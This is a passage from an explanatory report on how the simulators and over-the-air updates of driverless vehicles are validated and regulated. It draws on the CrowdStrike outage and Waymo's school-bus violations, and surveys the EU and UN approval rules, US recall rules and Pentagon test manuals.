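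A simulator can fail in the same way if its builders and the developers of the driving software share a wrong assumption. Repeating CrowdStrike's check would not have exposed the fault, but loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer running Falcon probably would have. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself more cautiously, but it sent files of this kind to all customers at once.

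CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that crashed every time they started couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. The company afterwards corrected the check, made Falcon verify the number of inputs, and widened its tests. It also began releasing these files in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and hired outside reviewers. The same precautions make sense for a robotaxi's maps and settings, which can look too minor to need a staged release.

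### The school buses of Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this in Austin, Texas, and in Atlanta. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). In that incident, a Waymo car came out of a side street and drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off.

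An update had caused at least part of the problem. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

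The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event it later linked to this fault. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

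The violations continued, and by 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight were therefore not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the August release. The district's lawyer wrote that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter reporting its software updates (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the correction, but the later violations could not. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the district's total to 24.

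The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, but it took part in a four-hour test in a district car park in early December, with two of its cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, examined the January case. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,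 and there was no crash.

That account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the investigation opened in January 2026 that it could take 12 to 14 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the correction was adequate. It has not found that the correction failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

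### Did the correction work?

The correction probably helped without solving the whole problem. Waymo's 12 citations linked to the fault fell within about seven weeks, or more than three every two weeks. The four Austin violations listed by Fox 7 Austin came in the eight weeks after 17 November, or one every two weeks. The comparison is rough, because the citations cover one fault across the fleet, the Austin count covers all violations in one city, and schools were closed for part of the second period. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the correction is also compatible with an improvement, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the inquiry opened almost a year after it.

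A proper answer requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that figure, along with every relevant test and simulation, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's latest filing keeps even the total number of incidents confidential.

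Waymo has said that its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, the 12 citations work out to one in about 1,750 encounters. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would then need 5,250 clean encounters to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate was lower. The whole fleet would have that many in less than two weeks, but a twentieth of the fleet would take 35 weeks. A cautious first stage could catch a correction that made the cars much worse, but it couldn't establish that the correction worked.

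Waymo argues that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, who commit thousands of school bus violations in Austin each year. Nobody outside the company can check this without the rate of violations per bus encounter for both. An Austin police official countered that about 98 per cent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. Still, a single correction should reach every car, so it is reasonable to expect the fleet not to repeat a violation after it has been corrected.

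### What the case says about testing a fix in simulation

Simulation seems well suited to finding a fault that occurs once in 1,750 encounters, because it can run far more than that overnight. To find this fault, a test of the August release had to include a stopped school bus and simulated traffic that could cause the software to classify the car as being in the way. The pass rule also had to require the car to stay still until the bus withdrew its stop arm, because a test that ended once the car had stopped would have passed the faulty release.

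Waymo's recall form states that validation of the correction was successful but does not describe the validation. In February 2026 the company's spokeswoman declined to tell TTNews whether Waymo had simulated encounters with stopped school buses. It is therefore unclear whether a simulator produced wrong results or engineers never tested the relevant scenario in it.

The evidence favours the second explanation for at least some of the violations. Engineers normally test a fix on the failures that led them to it. If the fix removes those failures, the test shows that they understood one cause, but other causes may remain. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. The Austin transport director also said that some cars hadn't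 stopped at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on.

The main correction changed what a car does once it knows that a bus has its signals on, but in the January violation the car asked a remote assistant whether the signals were on. If cars ask for help in 10 per cent of encounters and assistants wrongly clear them to go in one answer out of 200, the cars will pass a bus illegally once in 2,000 encounters, even with perfect driving software. That is close to the estimated rate of the original fault. A simulation in which remote assistants always answer correctly would show none of these violations.

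Shadow running might have caught the August fault. The old version would have waited for the bus while the new one recorded a decision to go, and engineers could have recognised the mistake without knowing what happened next. But the company would still have needed thousands of bus encounters and a reason to examine that particular disagreement between the versions.

Waymo could also have stopped driving at school-bus hours, as the district asked, which would have prevented violations at those times whether or not the simulations were right. This would have substantially reduced service, since school-bus hours cover more than eight hours of each school day, but there was also considerable uncertainty about the fix. Waymo accepted a similar restriction in another case, when it limited motorway driving while developing a remedy for the risk of its cars entering closed motorway construction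 zones, according to a 2026 recall letter from NHTSA.

### From a field event to a new scenario

Each of these violations can become a test for later updates. Engineers would normally proceed as follows:

1. They save the sensor data, the software version, the map and any messages to remote staff.
2. They rebuild the event in the simulator and run the version that was driving at the time. It should make the same mistake.
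3. They vary the scene, for example with another make of bus, a lower sun or a slower answer from the remote assistant.
4. They run the corrected version through these variants, then through the full set of older scenarios to look for side effects.
5. They keep the new scenarios for every future release.

The second step also tests the simulator. If the old software drives past the bus in reality but waits in the simulation, the simulation is missing something that affected the software's behavior. The stop arm may be too easy to see, or the simulated traffic may never cause the software to classify the car as blocking the way. Engineers should find the difference before they test a fix, because if the old software already passes in the simulation, a pass by the updated software doesn't show that the fix works.

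Developers will tune the software until it handles the saved events, so passing them gradually stops being evidence that it will handle new ones. A company can reserve some field events for the final test before release. It can also use field records to improve other parts of the twin, such as its estimate of how often remote assistants give a wrong answer.

### Comparing predicted and observed rates

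Before release, engineers can write down how often they expect an event to happen, then compare that with what the fleet does. If the simulator predicts E events and the fleet has O, a simple measure of the difference is:

z = (O − E) / √E

If a company predicts 4 hard stops per 1,000 trips, it should expect 40 in the first 10,000. If it observes 62, that is about 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than chance would normally produce, so the simulator probably underestimates hard stops. If the prediction comes from a small number of simulated runs, engineers must also allow for the prediction's margin of error. They should compare predicted and observed rates separately for rain, dusk and other conditions, because a simulator that predicts too many failures in rain and too few at dusk can still get the total right.

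The check is much weaker for crashes. If the simulator predicts 0.5 crashes in the first stage and the true expected number is 2.5, there is an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. Accurate predictions of hard stops give some reassurance about crashes, but the simulator may miss the unusual situations in which crashes happen.

Favarò and colleagues say that extra monitoring during a rollout helps show whether the new release performs as predicted, and Waymo says it uses post-deployment data to validate its predictions. Neither publication reports a predicted rate alongside an observed one, which would be the most useful evidence for judging the company's simulator.

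The observed rate can also be wrong, because a company's monitoring may miss events. In Austin, cameras on all 519 of the district's buses provide an independent record. Suppose Waymo's monitoring recorded 15 violations and the cameras recorded 20, with 12 appearing in both records. Monitoring would then have recorded 12 of the 20 violations on camera, or 60 per cent. If it recorded the same share of all violations, the true total would be 15/0.6, or 25, including two missing from both records. This estimate would be too low if both tend to miss the same events, for instance in heavy rain. A company that counted only its own 15 would underestimate the violation rate by 40 per cent, and might then conclude that a simulator was accurate when it had predicted too few violations.

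## How regulators and test authorities judge whether a simulator can be trusted

Waymo's reviewers judge evidence from their own company's simulator. In Europe, a government authority also has to approve a driverless vehicle before its maker can sell it. In the American military, officials have to accept a simulator before its results count in an operational test. These outside authorities can't repeat millions of simulated runs, so they examine the simulator and how the developer uses it.

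### Verification, validation and accreditation

To verify a simulator, engineers check that it correctly computes the model they meant to build, which they can do without a real vehicle. The braking formula from earlier gives the taxi a stopping distance of 16.8 metres from 50 kilometres per hour. Suppose the simulator moves the taxi in steps of 0.1 seconds and assumes that its speed stays constant during each step. The simulated taxi then travels about 0.7 metres too far, because a braking car loses speed during the step. If engineers halve the step, the error should halve. If it doesn't, the code probably contains a mistake.

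Regulators and test authorities validate a simulator by comparing its results with the real world. In the earlier example, the braking model failed this check at 80 kilometres per hour, where the real taxi needed 3.6 metres more to stop than the model predicted. A model can fail this check even if its code has no errors.

Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator for a stated purpose. An official might accept the braking model for testing planner updates at up to 50 kilometres per hour on dry or damp asphalt, but refuse it for motorways. The US Department of Defense's general policy on accreditation is DoD Instruction 5000.61, which the department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) lists among the rules for testing autonomous systems.

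The purpose matters because an error that is harmless in one test can change the result of another. An error of 0.7 metres hardly matters if the taxi stops 5 metres short of the scooter rider, but it could reverse the result if the taxi stops half a metre short. Likewise, Volvo's simulator with ideal sensors is suitable for testing planner updates but not retrained perception networks. The Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 received accreditation "with limitations" for the same reason.

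### The European credibility assessment

Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad point out that UN guidelines on automated driving require makers to show that their virtual toolchain (the simulator and all the models and programs connected to it) is credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, sets out such an assessment in detail. The UN's Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has an annex with almost the same title as that assessment.

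Assessors first examine how the maker manages the simulator. The maker has to record what changed in each release of the toolchain, store every version whose results it uses for certification, and trace each result to the version that produced it. If a model uses random numbers, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly. The maker also has to explain why it trusts any outside suppliers and the people who validate and use the simulator.

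Next, the maker defines the toolchain's scope by stating what the simulations are for, what the models leave out and how closely simulated and real results must agree. It also considers how much harm a simulation error could cause. A model used to determine whether the taxi stops in time needs the full assessment, while a tool that only draws graphs may need none.

Verification then covers errors in the code and numerical errors such as the one caused by the 0.1-second step. It includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the model's inputs to find out which ones affect the result most. Suppose they know the taxi's brake delay τ and tyre grip μ with a typical error of 0.05 each (in seconds for τ). At 50 kilometres per hour, the error in τ changes the stopping distance by 0.7 metres and the error in μ changes it by 1.0 metre. Grip therefore deserves more measurement. If the two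 errors are independent, the typical error in the stopping distance is:

σ = √(0.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 metres

The regulation requires the maker to add a safety margin that reflects this uncertainty. If the margin is twice the typical error, a simulated taxi would have to stop at least 2.4 metres short of the rider to pass. Engineers who fit τ and μ to the same braking tests also have to account for the correlation between the errors in the two values.

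The maker validates the simulation by comparing it with physical tests. It can validate the sensor models, the vehicle model and the road environment separately, or the complete system. It chooses the measures, such as detection rate or the moment the brakes engage, and sets the threshold for acceptable agreement. The regulation requires the maker to justify that threshold but gives no figure.

It also says the chosen scenarios should be enough to show that the toolchain performs the same way outside them, which is very hard to do. The braking model, for example, matched the real taxi at the two speeds used to fit it but not at a higher speed.

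Finally, the maker collects all this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. The authority assesses the documents and can carry out its own physical tests. The authority can't overrule the maker's judgement of its staff's expertise, so that part of the assessment is close to a self-declaration.

### What simulation can't replace in an EU approval

EU approval requires physical tests even if the simulator is fully credible. The authority must conduct or witness these tests, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. The minimum list includes a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour and a cyclist crossing at 15. A scooter appears on the list only as a fallen object in the road, so an authority that wanted to test the taxi's encounter with a scooter rider would have to request an extra scenario.

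After approval, the maker must report safety-critical events without delay and send a broader report every year. The annual report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with its pre-launch assessment. This comparison could reveal that a simulator predicted too few failures, provided the maker's monitoring records the failures.

EU rules still limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment is a step towards lifting this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. Starting there makes sense, because engineers can reproduce a car park much more completely than a city, and a car at that speed needs only a few metres to stop.

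### The UN's global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The global technical regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

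Both use what the UN calls a multi-pillar method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global text as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety management system, a documented safety case and monitoring after release. Each kind of test is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others. Simulation covers many situations, track tests check some of them with a real vehicle, and road tests may reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

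Virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", UN News (2026) reports. But the draft relied on evidence of safety rather than explicit performance figures, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Two weeks before the vote, a requirement for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain was still a proposed amendment (GlobalAutoRegs).

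How strict the criteria are in practice will depend partly on unfinished guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to help makers, authorities and inspection bodies interpret the requirements in the same way. Its drafters planned to submit a restructured version to a UN working party in September 2026. Until the guidance is final, two authorities could read the same simulation handbook and reach different conclusions. China has also said its national regulation will add more detailed provisions to the UN text.

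The UN is also considering virtual tests for ordinary vehicle rules. Participants at a 2026 workshop discussed letting manufacturers use them instead of physical tests, but left several questions open, including what qualifications authorities need, how to define levels of credibility and how large the safety margins should be (GlobalAutoRegs). Countries would have to settle the same questions for driverless cars before they could be sure of treating the same simulated result alike.

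### When an update needs a new approval

An approval covers the vehicle as the authority assessed it, and an update can change that vehicle overnight. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs how makers handle such changes. The authority first audits the maker's update process and issues a certificate for up to three years. For each update, the maker then has to:

1. identify the vehicles that will receive it and check that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
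2. find out which other systems depend on the software it changes;
3. assess and record whether it affects anything covered by an approval, adds or removes a function, or affects another system needed for safe driving;
4. contact the approval authority if it changes an approved characteristic.

The authority decides whether the existing approval still applies, needs an extension, or must be replaced by a new one. An extension may require more tests. The software carries an identification number that changes when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so inspectors can tell which approved version a vehicle has. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must return to the previous version or a safe state.

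A new colour scheme for the passenger screen would normally need no approval, but a retrained perception network clearly could, because it affects which road users the taxi detects. A different set of sensors might even create a new vehicle type, because the EU rules define a type partly by the design of its driving system.

The maker classifies each update first, however, so the authority may never see one that the maker wrongly classifies as minor. That could easily happen with a release like the Waymo one behind some of the school-bus violations, which were a side effect of a change made for other reasons. A maker under Regulation 156 would have had to foresee that effect or find it in tests. The regulation requires suitable processes for testing software, but it doesn't specify how well an updated car has to drive or how accurate the simulator has to be.

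### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a vehicle before sale. None of those standards measures how well an automated system drives. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most vehicles sold in the country, quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

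A maker can therefore install an update without first showing NHTSA any simulation results. If it finds a safety defect, it has to notify the agency and fix the defect for free. This counts as a recall even if the fix is another over-the-air update. NHTSA can check compliance with existing standards, investigate, demand test records and order a recall. States can set their own conditions for driverless cars, so a company may need a permit in one state but not in another.

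The American system lets a company correct a dangerous fault within days, but officials might not examine the simulator until the fault has appeared on the road. NHTSA requested Waymo's school-bus simulations after the violations had begun. An approval authority could have asked for them earlier, but it would have found the fault only if the tests included a scenario that exposed it.

The UN rules don't change American law by themselves. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the global agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can give written notice if it finds it can't. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, supported the draft's focus on performance (AAMVA, 2026).

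### The Pentagon's test manuals

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It distinguishes ordinary test data, which developers and testers share, from an independent set that developers never see. The independent set must share no examples with the other sets and must include unfamiliar conditions. Testers may expand it over time.

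Several of the manual's requirements are well suited to updates. Testing has to keep pace with changes to the AI model and continue after the system enters service. Testers also have to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware, as engineers do with the taxi's perception network.

But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. That is a large gap, because the agent that beat a pilot in DARPA's 2020 simulated dogfights was trained with reinforcement learning. The independent data may also be synthetic, so testers would still need to know whether the generator is realistic.

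DoD Manual 5000.102 covers the verification, validation and accreditation of models used in operational and live-fire tests. It is one of five manuals that accompany a general, department-wide instruction on such testing, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

In May 2025, five months after both manuals appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would roughly halve DOT&E, the office that had written them. His memo limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

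The cuts reduced the number of people outside the armed services who can question test results. The manuals remain, as do the services' own test agencies, which plan and run the tests. DOT&E also approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for the programmes it oversees, so a smaller staff has to review each request faster or oversee fewer programmes. It is hard for outsiders to judge how this has affected simulators, because much of the relevant evidence is classified. The risk is greatest for simulators like the F-35's, whose shortfalls the public learned about largely from DOT&E's reports.

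### Who should check the maker's work

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers in the US, supported adopting the UN's global rules but objects to how detailed their simulator requirements are. It calls the credibility provisions "extremely prescriptive", especially those on the qualifications of individual staff, and complains that the provisions don't define how much validation is enough. It also warns that extensive safety documentation can freeze specifications and slow the frequent updates that improve a system.

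By the earlier calculation, a company needs about 300 matched tests without a disagreement to claim that fewer than 1 in 100 simulated passes would fail in reality. If each test takes ten minutes, that is 50 hours of track time. If the company has to make the claim separately for ten kinds of condition, it needs 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour days. A company that releases an update every month couldn't do this for each update on one track.

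The EU rules allow makers to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. A new planner doesn't make the braking model less accurate, so the old braking tests remain useful. After retraining a perception network, however, engineers would need to compare its responses to real and simulated images again. It is harder to decide which old evidence an update has made invalid, and the maker has an interest in concluding that little has changed.

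Self-assessment is open to objection because the maker controls nearly every step. Under the EU rules, the maker chooses the validation scenarios, sets the acceptable error and writes the handbook. Under the UN rules, an authority may run virtual confirmatory tests, according to a European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. If the authority uses the maker's toolchain, its tests will contain the same errors. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad add that no universally accepted standards exist for evaluating virtual toolchains, so an authority can't check the maker's methods against an agreed list.

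The makers propose that authorities audit their processes and documents, concentrate on the reliability of simulation results, and act on problems found after release. The Alliance accepts independent review in principle but wants makers to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. It argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN rules envisage. This lack of expertise is a serious practical problem, but it also means that auditors could approve a well-organised handbook without detecting a bad sensor model.

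The Alliance also fears that lawyers could use safety documents against makers in court, and wants legal protection for internal analyses. A maker with no protection has a reason to describe its simulator's limitations vaguely, but too much protection might keep people injured by a faulty update from finding out what the company knew.

To avoid relying on a maker's assessment of its own simulator, authorities need outside assessors, tests that the maker can't prepare for, and physical checks. The physical checks don't have to repeat all the maker's work. Suppose 5 per cent of the tests passed in simulation would fail on a track. If an authority picks 20 of the passed tests at random and repeats them with a real car, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With 60 tests, the chance is 95 per cent. These figures hold only if the authority chooses the tests, because a maker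 could choose the easiest ones.

At ten minutes each, 60 checks would take about ten hours, which is reasonable for a retrained perception network but excessive for a corrected street name. The two sides could probably agree to scale the checks to each update's risk, since the Alliance already asks for a risk-based approach and the EU rules already rank models by the harm their errors could cause. They would still have to agree on who assigns the risk level, because a maker that can classify its own update as low-risk can avoid most of the checks.
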